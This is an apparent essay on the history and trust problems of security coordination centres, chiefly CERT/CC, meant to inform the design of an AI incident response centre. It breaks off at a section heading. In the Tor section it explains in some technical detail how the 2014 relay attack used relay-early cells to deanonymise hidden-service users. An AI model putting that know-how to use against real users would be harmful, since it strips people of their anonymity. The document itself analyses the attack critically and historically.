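# How security coordination centres lost reporters' trust, and what an AI response centre should do differently

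## What a coordination centre does and what reporters entrust to it

A security coordination centre receives reports of flaws in computer systems, passes them in confidence to the people who can fix them, and then warns the public. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the first one, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. CERT stood for Computer Emergency Response Team. Hundreds of similar teams have followed in governments, companies and universities. An AI response centre would do the same work for AI systems, handling both flaws in models and incidents that have already happened.

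The reporter is the person or organisation that gives the centre a report. The vendor is the maker of the affected product, which for an AI model is the developer. Until the vendor has fixed a flaw, attackers can use a good description of it to carry out an attack, so a centre can only work if strangers are willing to trust it with dangerous material.

### One flaw, from report to advisory

In November 2026, CERT/CC published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a warning about a flaw in several programs that run on Apple computers. Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same name, but some archive tools and software installers compare names byte by byte and treat them as different. An attacker with access to the machine can use the alternative spelling to bypass a program's checks and overwrite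 a file the program was supposed to protect. Because the flaw affected products from several vendors, no single company could fix it for everyone.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The centre has no task in the first phase, when somebody else finds the flaw, or in the last, when the people who run the affected machines install the fix.

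The finder normally tries the vendor first and turns to the centre if that fails or the case is too big. CERT/CC tells reporters that it typically responds in 24 to 48 hours. It gives low priority to reports that include neither a proposed fix nor a proof of concept (code or steps that demonstrate the flaw), so reporters often hand over something close to a working attack on the first day.

Analysts then check whether the report is correct and how serious the flaw is, and decide whether to take the case. They often decline flaws in software with few users, and sometimes decline excellent reports because they lack the staff. The pressure on staff is growing. According to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, gained more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026. AI tools find more real flaws, but also produce more plausible-looking reports that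 somebody has to sort.

If CERT/CC accepts the case, it forwards the report to the affected vendors "as soon as practical". Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it includes the reporter's name and contact details unless the reporter objects. Each vendor checks the claim against its own product and prepares a fix, while the centre coordinates the vendors' work and helps develop stopgap measures for users.

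The embargo, during which only chosen recipients know about the flaw, runs from here until publication. Participants often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, and work only because everyone agrees to respect them. Participants sometimes break that agreement. In October 2026, details of a flaw nicknamed php2shell appeared on a public discussion site a day early. The security company Akamai said that a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and that attacks began before most administrators knew they had anything to patch.

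The last step is the advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and how to limit its harm. CERT/CC's advisories, called Vulnerability Notes, credit the reporter unless the reporter prefers to stay anonymous. They also include statements from vendors, including those who dispute CERT/CC's assessment. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its site, but the reporter still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

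In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, on an agreed date. Full disclosure means publishing all the details whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC justifies its own role by arguing that finders who see no responsible route to publication will go public by themselves to force the vendor to act. It even suggests a mailing list named Full Disclosure to reporters whose case it has declined and whose vendor won't answer, though it asks them to withhold working attack code. The possibility of full disclosure also helps make coordinated disclosure effective, because a vendor has good reason to keep to the agreed date if the reporter can publish at any time.

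### Why reporters use an intermediary

A lone finder could do all of this by email, and many do when the flaw is in a single product. This is harder when dozens of vendors share the flaw, because the finder must work out who they are, find somebody at each company who understands the message, and persuade them all to stay quiet until the slowest is ready. A centre has already done this work for earlier flaws. Richard Pethia, who directed CERT at Carnegie Mellon from 1988 to 2016, told Communications of the ACM that his staff had built "fast, secure channels into about 800 software development organizations."

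Vendors can also be bad at handling reports from outsiders. Many have no staff to receive them, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which likens newcomers' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial. A message from a known centre is harder to ignore than one from a stranger. Some reporters also have legal worries, because they may be bound by a non-disclosure agreement or fear a threat from the vendor's lawyers. CERT/CC directs them to a legal guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* lists a wish to remain anonymous as a reason to ask for help.

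Reporter and vendor may also disagree about whether the flaw is real, how much harm it could do, or when to publish. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* presents the "relative neutrality" of a third party as a way to calm these disputes. Neutrality here means handling each report by published rules that favour no vendor, sponsor, government or police force. CERT/CC publishes its rules, but they leave much to its staff's judgement. Staff set the publication date by "the best interests of the community overall" and share early knowledge with parties with whom they have "a trusted relationship". It is much harder for a reporter to check whether staff judged the community's interests fairly than to check whether 45 days have passed.

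An intermediary adds risk because it gathers many unfixed flaws in one place and shares each with more people. CERT/CC warns that the chance of a broken embargo "grows dramatically" as more parties join, and recommends shorter embargoes for large cases.

### CERT/CC and the bodies people confuse with it

CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student that began to spread on 2 November 1988. It hit about 6,000 computers, Claims Journal (2015) reported, and clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT. Two DARPA scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, spent 72 hours helping universities check and share each other's fixes, then urged the head of their agency to create a permanent team. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software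 Engineering Institute (SEI) agreed to start one. Scherlis later told Communications of the ACM that it had to be "a safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share things they might not want to make public. Officials saw the same need at the time. Papers filed with the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, with beating the worm. They add that the government could call on that network again only with its "support and trust".

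The founders wanted that trust, and they also wanted close links with the state. In its announcement of the new team, DARPA (1988) stressed the SEI's "close ties to the Department of Defense" and listed "investigative agencies, where appropriate" among the contacts the team would build. CERT/CC's connection to the authorities was therefore public from the first month, though later critics sometimes wrote as though it had started out purely civilian and drifted towards them.

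The SEI is still a defence body in important respects. It is a federally funded research and development center, a nonprofit that does research for the US government under a long-term arrangement. Software Engineering Institute's *About the SEI* lists it as one of ten such centers sponsored by the Defense Department, and Software Engineering Institute's *Work with Us* says a sponsoring agreement with the department sets its mission, scope and policy. In 2025 the Air Force awarded Carnegie Mellon a five-year, $1.5 billion contract to run the institute, without competing bids, according to Military Aerospace's *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence*. The contract pays for the whole SEI, including an AI Security Incident Response Team that Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* lists among the institute's achievements. This doesn't prove that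 the Defense Department ever steered the handling of a report, but a reporter in another country, or one who has found a flaw that a spy agency would like to keep secret, has to trust CERT/CC's independence largely without evidence.

CERT/CC is only one part of the SEI's CERT Division, which grew out of it. *The CERT Division*, from the Software Engineering Institute, describes a research organisation of more than 200 people that works with law enforcement, among others, and whose fields include forensics, malicious code analysis and digital investigations. Pethia said that his staff helped official responders when called, for example by showing them how to collect data from affected systems "in a forensically sound way". This work is respectable, but it is a different job from keeping a reporter's secret, and people working under the CERT name do both.

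US-CERT was a third body, a government unit that the Department of Homeland Security established in September 2003 to coordinate the nation's defence against cyber attacks. In a 2004 list of questions and answers, US-CERT said that it worked jointly with CERT/CC and gave its locations as Washington and Pittsburgh, which probably made the two harder to tell apart. CERT/CC used to forward reports about government websites to US-CERT and now sends them to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. From 2020, CISA also relied on VINCE, a case-handling platform that CERT/CC developed and hosted. On 17 September 2026 CISA switched to a platform that it runs itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). CERT/CC still publishes advisories, including the one on Apple file names. Reporters therefore need to check whose form they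 are using, because CERT/CC's goes to a university institute and CISA's goes straight to a government agency.

The names became important after the 2014 attack on users of Tor, an anonymity network. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) used the short name, which could mean anyone in the division. Just Security's *The FBI Should Stop Undermining Norms Before They Take Root* used "CERT/CC researchers", which refers to the centre that takes in confidential reports. Neither article shows that the people involved handled such reports.

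### Five things a reporter relies on

Whatever the centre is called, a reporter who sends it an unfixed flaw is counting on five things.

1. The vendor will fix the flaw, or the centre will publish it, within a reasonable time. CERT/CC has had a written commitment here since 2000, when it announced the 45-day limit reported by Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. It keeps the right to move the date, or not to publish at all.

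2. Early knowledge will go only to people who need it. CERT/CC's policy limits it to those who "can contribute to the solution" and whom it trusts. The list of examples is a long one, though. It takes in vendors whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure who may be at risk, and CERT/CC's own sponsors. A reporter might fairly ask what a sponsor contributes to a fix, and might have asked the same about the companies that could pay for early access from 2001.

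3. Nobody will use the report for an attack. This is the expectation that reporters are least likely to spell out, because a breach would turn the centre into its own opposite. CERT/CC's disclosure policy contains no rule about it. Just Security cites a United Nations expert group which suggested that response teams should not "engage in malicious international activity", but that is a norm for governments, and an individual reporter can't enforce it.

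4. Nobody will use the report against the reporter. A researcher may have tested a system without permission. A company that reports a break-in is admitting that its defences failed. CERT/CC suggests that people who want to stay anonymous use a pseudonym and a throw-away email account, which is sound advice, since a centre can't reveal a name it never had. Austria has gone further and written the option into law: under an act in force since 1 October 2026, the national response team can take anonymous reports of flaws, as explained in Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026).

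5. The centre will account for its mistakes. Reporters see very little of what happens to their reports. CERT/CC undertakes to tell them about significant changes, but only so far as it can do so without revealing what others have told it in confidence. That limit is reasonable, and it also means that a careless centre and a discreet one look much the same from outside. If something does go wrong, the reporter depends on the centre to say what happened, which data it involved and who has the data now.

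A centre that fails on any of these has few ways to make people keep reporting. Some reporting is compulsory. The Austrian act, for example, obliges organisations to report significant incidents, but it treats newly found flaws separately. CERT/CC knows of no requirement that finders report flaws to the affected vendors, and says in its guide that doing nothing is often a perfectly reasonable choice. By the early 2000s, finders could also sell their reports to firms such as iDefense, which passed the information to their subscribers.

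In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) used an economic model to compare such a firm with a CERT-type centre that pays its reporters nothing. An unregulated firm has an incentive to leak flaws, because leaks endanger non-subscribers and so make the subscription worth more. The public then almost always does worse than under the CERT-type centre. If regulation stops the leaks, the CERT-type centre can still serve the public better, but only if people find enough flaws without being paid to look. Kannan and Telang assume that these volunteers report what they find, which a centre that has lost their confidence can't assume.

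Just Security's article states that "less trust means less information." The reasoning seems sound, but the article gives no figures for reports that people withheld. Such figures would be hard to collect because a centre has no record of the flaws people chose not to report.

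## What happened in the 2014 attack on Tor users

From January to July 2014, researchers at the SEI, the institute that houses CERT/CC, attacked the live Tor network and linked some users to the hidden websites they had looked up. The FBI later obtained data from the attack. How badly this reflects on CERT/CC depends on the technical details and the order of events, and at least one prominent critic corrected his account of them.

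### How Tor hides its users

Tor normally sends a user's traffic through a chain of three relays, which are computers that volunteers run around the world. The first relay has the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the last has the address of the site the user wants, but no relay has both. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the technique to protect intelligence work online (Ridgway, 2017, *Who's hacking whom?*). By 2015 about two million people a day were using Tor, according to *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises*, a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by researchers at University College London.

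The first relay in the chain is called the entry guard. In 2014 a user's Tor software picked three guards and kept them for some time before replacing them. Picking a new first relay for every connection would be riskier, because a frequent user would eventually pick one run by an attacker.

Most people use Tor to reach ordinary websites, but about 3% of the traffic goes to hidden services, sites that exist only inside Tor and have addresses ending in ".onion". A hidden service conceals where its server is, as well as who visits. It uploads a short record, called a descriptor, to certain relays that act as directories. A visitor's software fetches the descriptor to learn how to make contact, and the two sides then connect at a meeting point inside the network. Hidden services included the drug market Silk Road 2.0, as well as search engines and social networks.

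Someone who runs the relays at both ends of a Tor connection can compare the traffic at each end, conclude that it belongs to the same connection, and so learn both the user's address and the destination. Tor's developers call this traffic confirmation, and in 2014 they still described preventing it as an open research problem.

### What the attacking relays did

The fullest technical account is *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), by Roger Dingledine, the Tor Project's director, who signs his blog posts "arma". *Tor security advisory* reported that about 115 fast relays had joined the network on 30 January 2014, all in two blocks of addresses. Together they held about 6.4% of the network's guard capacity. A scanning program flagged them when they joined, but Tor's developers decided the relays made up too small a share of the network to worry about.

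The relays ran steadily enough to qualify for two jobs, entry guard and hidden service directory. The attack needed both:

1. A user looked up a hidden service, and the user's software happened to ask one of the attacking directories.
2. The directory sent a coded signal back down the chain, spelling out the name of the service.
3. The signal reached the user's entry guard.
4. If the attackers also ran that guard, they read the name there and matched it with the user's IP address, which a guard always knows.

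The code used two kinds of cells, the small packets in which Tor moves its data. Tor's developers had added one kind, the "relay early" cell, in 2008 to stop people from building very long chains. They limited how many of these cells could travel away from the user but not how many could travel towards the user. The attackers used the two kinds like the dots and dashes of Morse code. No honest relay sent "relay early" cells towards users, so anyone watching for them at a guard could be almost certain what they meant. Ordinary traffic confirmation relies on statistics about timing and volume, though Dingledine conceded that it would probably have worked here too.

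The same method could also reveal a hidden service's location if the service uploaded its descriptor through an attacking guard. For visitors, the attackers learned which IP address had looked up which service. They probably couldn't see which pages a visitor read, or even whether the visitor opened the site, so a person who looked up Silk Road 2.0 out of curiosity left the same record as a person who sold heroin there.

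### How many people it exposed

To estimate the scale, suppose that each user picks three guards at random, weighted by capacity. Each pick has a 0.936 probability of avoiding the attackers, so about 18% of users (1 − 0.936³) get at least one attacking guard. Users also replaced their guards from time to time. For someone who replaced all three once during the attack, the probability rises to about 33% (1 − 0.936⁶). With a single guard and no replacement it would have been 6.4%, which explains why Tor's developers responded by preparing to move users from three guards to one.

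These percentages measure how many users were within reach, which is more than the number the attackers identified. To be identified, a user also had to look up a hidden service, through the bad guard, at a directory the attackers ran. Most users probably never did. Regular visitors to a hidden service were in more danger. The directories holding its descriptor change at intervals, as a commenter under arma's advisory pointed out, so they would probably include an attacking relay eventually. If Tor had two million users, 18% would be 360,000 people. The researchers claimed in a conference abstract that an attacker could unmask "hundreds of thousands" of users in a couple of months. Nobody has published how many users the researchers unmasked.

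The attack also exposed users to people who had nothing to do with it. The attackers sent the service's name as the signal, though they could have sent a random number and kept a private list matching numbers to services. Encryption hid the signal between relays, but every relay on the path could see it because it was in the cells' headers, not their encrypted contents. A stranger running a guard could therefore read the name if they knew the code, or if they had kept logs and worked it out afterwards. The 18% estimate leaves out users exposed in this way.

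Dingledine also worried about intelligence agencies that record encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it later. If the attack was research, he wrote, it was irresponsible because it put users at risk indefinitely. That seems fair even if one accepts every other defence of the project, since a random number would have served the researchers just as well.

### From the conference proposal to the accusation

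Researchers from CERT proposed a talk to Black Hat, a large security conference, between 18 February and 4 April 2014, according to a timeline that Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten compiled for the university's CITP. Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord were to give the talk. The attacking relays had been running for at least 19 days when the talk was proposed. The Tor Project heard about the research between March and May and asked for details, which the researchers declined to give.

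Black Hat accepted the talk in early June and published the abstract, which Ridgway reproduces. Volynkin and McCord promised dozens of real cases, from drug markets to users of child abuse sites, and put the total cost of the attack at just under $3,000. They wrote, "We know because we tested it, in the wild", which left little doubt that they had tried the attack on real people.

In late June the researchers gave the Tor Project a few hints, which were enough for the developers to start looking for such an attack on the network. On 4 July they found the relays and removed them. On 21 July, Black Hat announced that it had dropped the talk. Lawyers for the SEI and Carnegie Mellon had told the organisers that neither institution had approved the material for public release.

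Some people suspected that Tor had asked for the cancellation. The Tor Project denied this in *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (2014) and said it was still working with CERT on a coordinated disclosure, which it hoped to complete that week. In *Cancelled black hat talk*, a message to a public mailing list, Dingledine (2014) wrote that he thought he knew what the researchers had done and how to fix it, and that he was waiting for them to answer his mail. He said he was trying to be delicate because he didn't want to discourage other researchers from telling Tor about their discoveries. Nine days later, on 30 July, he announced two new versions of the software and wrote that he had stopped waiting: "I have timed out on them." His advisory appeared the same day. He still couldn't say for certain who had run the relays, but he hoped it was the Black Hat speakers, because otherwise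 somebody else had been doing it.

In January 2015, US authorities arrested Brian Farrell, whom they accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0. According to a 2015 press report quoted by Ridgway, an unnamed source had been giving the authorities the IP addresses of visitors to part of the site since the beginning of 2014. The dates matched those of the Tor attack. Schneier (2015) recalled in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* that Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, had guessed the connection the month Farrell was arrested.

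The suspicion became an open accusation in November 2015. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that a university had given the FBI information that led to arrests, and court papers referred to a "university-based research institute". Within hours the Tor Project named Carnegie Mellon. The Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* alleged that the FBI had paid the researchers to attack hidden service users "in a broad sweep" and then search the results for people to accuse of crimes. The project said it had "been told" that the payment was at least $1 million.

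Carnegie Mellon responded on 18 November with a three-paragraph statement, which Gizmodo's *Carnegie Mellon University Denies Being Paid $1M to Hack Tor* prints in full. The university complained of inaccurate reports about the SEI's work but did not identify any, and it did not mention Tor by name. It described the CERT Division's mission as finding flaws "so that they may be corrected". It said it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research, obeyed the lawful ones, and "receives no funding for its compliance". When Motherboard asked which reports were inaccurate, a university spokesman had nothing to add.

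### The order in United States v. Farrell

In January 2016, Farrell's lawyers asked the court to make the prosecution hand over more material about how the SEI had found him and what dealings it had with federal law enforcement. Judge Richard Jones refused on 23 February in the *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2016).

Jones's main reason was that Tor users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses. A person must normally show such an expectation to challenge a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. He relied mainly on *United States v. Forrester*, a 2007 appeals court decision that internet users can't expect privacy in the addresses of the sites they visit, because they should know that their internet providers use this information to direct traffic.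 He reasoned that Tor users likewise have to reveal their IP addresses to strangers who run relays. The Tor Project had itself warned users that they might not remain anonymous, so in his view they were taking "a significant gamble". He also agreed with another judge in the same district, who had treated a Tor user's IP address as public information in *United States v. Michaud*.

Jones therefore concluded that the SEI had not carried out a search, and that further detail about its technique could not help Farrell's defence. He found it overbroad to request documents about the SEI's dealings with the entire federal government over two years. He was satisfied with what prosecutors had already given the defence about contacts between the SEI and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. That material included contracts and the substance of meetings. Many of the filings were under seal,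 as Motherboard reported the day after the order, so the public could read little of this.

The Tor Project (2016) replied that the judge had not understood the network. A guard learns a user's address, but Tor keeps it apart from the destination, and the attackers had to interfere in two places to connect them. The objection is strong, because Farrell's address alone showed only that he used Tor, as two million other people did. It became useful to the police once somebody had linked it to Silk Road 2.0, and the SEI could make that link only by tampering with traffic at a point where Farrell was still anonymous. Jones discussed the address but said little about how it was linked to the site.

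Farrell pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received an eight-year sentence, so the argument was never tested at trial. Jones's order dealt only with evidence in one prosecution. He did not decide whether the SEI had behaved ethically or had broken any law by altering and intercepting other people's traffic. Dingledine had raised the legal question in his advisory, calling such experiments on real users "probably unwise from a legal perspective".

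### What is established and what is not

The order confirmed some facts that had been guesswork. The SEI ran relays on the Tor network and recorded Farrell's IP address there, and the Defense Department funded the research. Law enforcement obtained the address with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Unlike a search warrant, a subpoena usually doesn't require a judge to find that a crime has probably occurred. Jones did not mention the 115 relays or name Volynkin or McCord. The evidence linking the SEI's relays to the ones Tor removed is the matching dates, the abstract and the hints. Together they make a very strong case, and both Motherboard and the Tor Project treated the question as closed.

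Less is known about the Defense Department's part. The court filings give no sum for the research, according to IBTimes UK's *Breaking Tor*. Motherboard found that the SEI had also submitted a paper on unmasking Tor users to an academic conference in 2014, and that the paper was funded by a Defense Department contract and apparently relied on simulations. The funding doesn't show that anyone at the department asked for an attack on real users, or knew of one.

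The claim that the FBI paid at least $1 million remains unsubstantiated and shouldn't be used to judge the case. The Tor Project never named its source and didn't answer Motherboard's questions about the claim after the subpoena became known. An FBI spokesperson called the claim inaccurate. Gizmodo read Carnegie Mellon's statement as a denial too, but the university denied only that it received money for complying with subpoenas, which leaves open whether anybody paid for the research. Prosecutors gave Farrell's lawyers contracts involving the SEI, the Defense Department and the Justice Department. These are weak evidence of the payment, because Jones did not describe what they covered and the SEI does many kinds of work for the government.

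The public still doesn't know how the FBI learned that there was anything to subpoena. When Motherboard asked, an FBI spokeswoman suggested asking Carnegie Mellon, which referred to its November statement. One possible innocent explanation is that an agent read the abstract on Black Hat's website, which from early June 2014 said that two researchers had unmasked drug-trading sites and users of child abuse sites. But if the unnamed source began supplying addresses at the beginning of 2014, the FBI knew months before the abstract appeared. The press report is ambiguous, since its dates may refer to the period the data covered and not to when the source handed it over. The dates of the meetings between the SEI and the Justice Department might answer the question, but Jones did not give them.

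It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the project in advance. American universities have institutional review boards, committees that check research on human subjects. In its November 2015 post, the Tor Project reported "no indication yet" that Carnegie Mellon's board had been involved. The same day, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *Why the Tor attack matters*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, that the researchers had acted without the board's oversight, but he cited no document. The university has neither confirmed nor denied his claim.

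The SEI must have kept some of the data, or it would have had nothing to hand over. The search warrant in Farrell's case listed about 78 IP addresses that had visited the sellers' part of Silk Road 2.0. Ridgway puts the total for the research at around 1,000 addresses, but qualifies it with "supposedly". Motherboard connected the attack with a child pornography case in the United States and a drug case in Ireland. Because the police closed about 27 hidden sites in the operation that ended Silk Road 2.0, it also inferred that many more suspects were identified the same way. Dingledine had asked in his advisory what data the attackers had kept, how they were protecting it and whether they would destroy it, but he never reported an answer.

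### Whether CERT told the Tor Project

The accusation most damaging to a coordination centre came from Bruce Schneier, a widely read security writer. On 16 November 2015 he wrote that the researchers had submitted the flaw to CERT, that neither they nor CERT had told Tor, and that CERT/CC had therefore lost its credibility as an honest broker. A reader named Hal Lockhart asked for the source, because he could find none in the articles Schneier had linked to. On 14 December Schneier added a correction: "I was wrong. CERT did disclose to Tor." He didn't explain what had changed his mind. The post also dates the Black Hat talk to 2015, a year late, so it is weak evidence for either version.

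Tor's own messages from 2014 are better evidence, because the people waiting for the information wrote them at the time. In July the Tor Project said that somebody had "informally" shown it some materials, but that it had never received the slides or a description of the talk. Dingledine wrote in the advisory that his team spent several months trying to extract information and eventually got some hints about how "relay early" cells could help with traffic confirmation. The London researchers at Bentham's Gaze agreed that Tor had received hints but no advance notice.

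Schneier's first version is therefore wrong, because the researchers did tell Tor something, and it helped. But his correction overstates what they told Tor, if "disclose" has its usual meaning in coordinated disclosure. Tor's developers had to search their own network to discover that the attack was under way, and they wrote the fix without the full details.

The delay looks worse by CERT/CC's own standard. By 4 April at the latest, the researchers knew enough about the flaw to propose a conference talk. If an outsider had reported it to CERT/CC that day, the centre's 45-day limit would have run out on 19 May. Tor's users did not learn of the flaw until 30 July, when Tor told them. The researchers could also have ended the danger from their own relays at any time by switching them off.

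### Which part of CERT the researchers worked for

Another of Schneier's readers copied the speakers' biographies from Black Hat's website. Volynkin was a research scientist in the "CERT Cyber Security Solutions directorate". McCord was a software vulnerability analyst on the "Forensic Operations and Investigations team" at Carnegie Mellon's CERT. Both therefore worked under the CERT name, though neither biography mentions CERT/CC. McCord's team appears from its name to have done investigative work.

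No source shows that the researchers took anything from CERT/CC's case files, so the common claim that the centre used a confidential report to attack Tor users has no support. In their abstract, the researchers presented the flaws as new discoveries from their own analysis. Only Schneier suggested that a report passed through CERT at all. He wrote that the researchers had submitted the flaw, but gave no evidence. Even in his account the report was their own, so no outside reporter's confidence was broken. Colleagues could still have shared information informally, which nobody outside the SEI could detect.

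Reporters still had reason to be alarmed. In its July 2014 message, the Tor Project mentioned questions "for the presenter and for CERT" and working with CERT on disclosure, but didn't specify which part of CERT it meant. As the vendor of the affected product, it apparently couldn't, or didn't, distinguish between the people coordinating the disclosure and the colleagues of the people who had run the attack. An outsider submitting a report would have had no better chance of doing so. The SEI published no account of any barrier between its teams, and the designers of a new centre will have to decide whether such a barrier should be a binding rule.

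### The defence and the criticism

The best case for the SEI's project starts from the fact that security researchers find flaws by attacking things. Volynkin and McCord argued in their abstract that anyone with modest skills and a small budget could do what they had done. If so, a criminal gang or a hostile government might already have been doing it, and users were safer once Tor had closed the gap. One of Schneier's readers argued that people who build anonymity tools should expect others to study ways of breaking them. Another, Harry Johnston, pointed out that the attackers seemed to have used only their own servers, to which Tor had sent the traffic in the normal way. He thought the published evidence was too thin to condemn anyone.

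The defence of handing over the data is simpler, because a university that receives a lawful subpoena may try to contest or narrow it but can't ignore it. Several of Schneier's readers went further and thought it was plainly good to help catch drug dealers and people who download child abuse images.

A former CERT employee who knew nothing about the Tor project defended Carnegie Mellon's silence in a comment under Green's post. He wrote that staff like him had held Top Secret clearances and that some of the work was probably classified, so it was unfair to accuse the university of hiding an embarrassment. He also recalled serious discussions of ethics during his time there. Green replied that nobody would submit Top Secret work to Black Hat. If the researchers had once thought the project fit for a conference, the university could at least describe the safeguards they had used. Splinter's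 *Tor users captured by CMU had 'no reasonable expectation of privacy'* mentions another theory, popular among experts before the order, that the authorities had asked the university to keep quiet to protect continuing investigations.

Felten criticised CERT's staff for doing the opposite of CERT's job. He said they had carried out a long attack, withheld the information from the vendor, and then withheld it from the public after the fix. He could hardly think of an earlier case in which legitimate researchers had spent months undermining the security of real users. Felten was writing the day after the advisory, when he could only call the SEI's responsibility likely, but the court order later confirmed it. His claim about withholding is somewhat too strong, given the hints, which he included in his own timeline.

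Green was more concerned with the users. The attack ran for five months and may have unmasked thousands of people, some of whom depended on Tor to protect them from serious harm. He accepted that the researchers might have taken strict precautions to avoid identifying bystanders, but complained that nobody could tell because the university had published nothing. He also blamed his own field, writing that many computer scientists think review boards are for medical researchers and that their own work can't really hurt anyone. The Common Rule, the US government's regulation on human-subject research, covers federally supported studies in which disclosure could expose the subjects to criminal liability. According to a comment under Schneier's post signed by L. Jean Camp, this was clearly such a study. No agency is known to have ruled on the question.

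The subpoena is a weak answer to these criticisms, because it arrived after the researchers had done what the critics object to. Ridgway quotes Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that researchers who experiment on a live network and keep the data create a record that a court can demand. The SEI's team had alternatives. Dingledine recommended Shadow, a program for simulating Tor in a laboratory, and the SEI's own academic paper apparently used simulations. If the researchers needed proof from the live network, they could probably have sent the signal only for their own hidden services and looked those up from their own computers, which would have left them with no strangers' addresses to surrender.

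Green also rejected the idea that the SEI was separate enough from Carnegie Mellon to follow its own rules. He argued that the university put its name on CERT and enjoyed the prestige and funding, but seemed to have no control over whether the research was responsible. He asked the former CERT employee to imagine a university hospital with a government-funded unit that experimented on people without approval and refused to show its compliance records, citing national security. He expected that the hospital would soon force such a unit out.

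## Setting a publication deadline and keeping it

For its first twelve years, CERT/CC generally did not disclose a flaw until there was a fix for it, as Luening (2000) reported for the news site CNET in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*. This practice made sense because a warning about an unfixed flaw also reaches the people who would exploit it. But it let vendors control the publication date. If a vendor took six months to write a patch, CERT/CC said nothing for six months, and a vendor that never wrote one might never have to explain why.

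Flaws shared by several vendors made the problem worse. Suppose ten vendors share a flaw and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing its patch within two months. The chance that all ten finish in that time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A centre that waits for everyone will usually still be waiting for the slowest vendors after two months, while customers of the vendors that have finished don't know they need the patches.

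When the advisories did appear, they also gave few details. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), an article by the security engineer Brian Martin, sorted public warnings into three levels: general information, full technical detail, and working exploit code (a program that carries out the attack). Martin put CERT/CC's advisories in the lowest level and said such notices were often too vague for administrators to fix anything themselves. Administrators whose vendor had no patch learned little more than that they were in danger.

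### The argument on Bugtraq in 1994

Bugtraq, a public mailing list for discussing security flaws in full detail, started in 1993. Jeremy Rauch writes in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that until then the details had mostly stayed on closed lists of experts or in academic papers. Bugtraq was founded on the idea that people can only improve security if they understand the problems, so everyone should have the information and decide for themselves what to do with it. Rauch was a founder of the company that later ran the list, so he had a stake in the matter. He criticised vendors and response teams in general for their "quiet" approach and did not single out CERT/CC.

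Subscribers did single it out in April 1994. Paul Vixie thought the hostility was misplaced, and Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, defended CERT/CC by setting out what usually happened:

1. An attacker finds a flaw.
2. Many attackers use it.
3. A defender notices and tells CERT/CC.
4. CERT/CC tells the vendors.
5. Some vendors put together a patch, and others ignore the message.
6. CERT/CC announces that the flaw exists, without details, and points to the patches and to workarounds.
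7. The remaining attackers learn about the flaw and use it.
8. Defenders eventually work out what the flaw was.

Vixie wished the last step came sooner. But he saw no way to inform only the good guys, or enough of them to matter, so he thought CERT/CC's approach was close to "do-least-evil". He added ruefully that the last major hole CERT/CC had announced was one of his own.

Matthew Gream replied the same day that CERT/CC often withheld information about problems for long periods, whether to wait for a patch or for some other reason, while attackers kept exploiting them (Gream, 1994). His example was a "tcp sniffer", a program that secretly records network traffic. He alleged that CERT/CC had known about it for some 18 months and announced it only when its use had reached "plague proportions", which he called gross negligence. He gave no source for the 18-month figure.

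Vixie was mostly defending the lack of detail, and he had a good argument, since an advisory that explains exactly how to attack a system helps attackers whenever it is published. But Gream was complaining about the date. Vixie's own list supports Gream on this point, because many attackers are already using the flaw by the second step and CERT/CC doesn't hear of it until the third. In such a case, silence keeps the flaw secret from the remaining attackers but also from every defender. The lack of a patch is also a poor excuse for saying nothing about the sniffer, which was a tool and not a flaw in one company's product.

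A centre can partly satisfy both men by setting the publication date in advance and leaving out the attack code. CERT/CC took another six years to adopt this practice.

### The policy of October 2000

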